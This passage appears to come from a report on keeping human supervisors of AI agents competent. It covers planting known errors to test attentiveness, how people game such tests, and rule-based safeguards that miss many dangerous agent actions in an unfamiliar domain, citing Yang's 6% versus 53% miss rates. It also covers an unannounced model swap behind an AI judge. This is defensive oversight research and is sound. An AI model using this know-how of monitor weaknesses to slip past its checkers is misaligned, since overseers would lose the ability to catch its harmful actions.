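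Employees may reasonably see hidden tests as surveillance. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, support planting known errors to check whether overseers are still attentive, but warn that employers could use the data to judge people's performance. They suggest responding to missed errors with a break, a change of task or retraining. A company could also test individuals only in sessions they know about, and use anonymous tests in ordinary work to measure the team. Comparing the two results would show whether the known tests overstate what people catch in practice.

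Detection rates measured in tests may not overstate detection in the field by much. EPRI describes a comparison in which 12 analysts looked for cracks in steam generator tubes under test conditions and two others examined the same tubes in the field. The two groups' detection rates were almost identical. But this was a single study of a narrow task, so a team supervising agents could easily show a larger gap, especially if its members are also doing other work.

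People could also game the tests by rejecting everything, which the false alarm limit prevents, or by passing the answers to colleagues. In an ultrasonic inspection test that EPRI describes, the American Petroleum Institute gives each candidate a different set of samples and never reveals which ones had flaws. Candidates who never see the answers can't learn from their mistakes, so an employer needs separate cases for practice with feedback. Employers also have a reason to choose easy test cases, to get their staff approved, and an outside tester would make that harder.

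Another objection is that someone who passes a test on one kind of action may still be bad at judging another. This is a reason to qualify people for specific actions, as the early NASA standard did. Each qualification covered only one inspector using one procedure, and lasted three years. Software safeguards have the same weakness. Yang's fixed rules missed 6% of dangerous actions in a collection that had helped to develop them, but 53% in a collection from a different field.

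Supervisors therefore need retesting when the task, the agent's tools or the underlying model changes. They may not know when that happens. In Yang's experiment, the provider used a different model version from the one requested for 50 of one AI judge's 112 batches, and in most cases the only sign was in a detailed log. A few planted actions every month could reveal an unannounced change.

The objection about disuse is more troubling, because it applies even to supervisors who have passed. Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing automated systems erodes the skills that oversight requires. EPRI's review includes evidence from US Air Force workshops that supports part of this. Inspectors who spent most or all of the week looking for cracks with fluorescent dye found 76%, 50% and 81% of them on three sets of parts. Occasional inspectors found 60%, 30% and 59% on the same sets. Length of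 experience showed no clear link with performance. The regular inspectors also raised more false alarms on two of the three sets, so they may have found more cracks partly because they were more willing to report one.

Supervisors get less practice as the checker improves. In OpenAI's snapshot, people had to make only three decisions for every 10,000 actions. At that rate, three years between tests is probably too long. Staff at the US nuclear regulator questioned whether examiners stayed proficient for that long, and EPRI found that only 57% passed when they had to requalify. Planted actions would provide some practice, but Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that people regularly do the underlying work without AI. The accountant in the example could close one month's accounts by hand every quarter.
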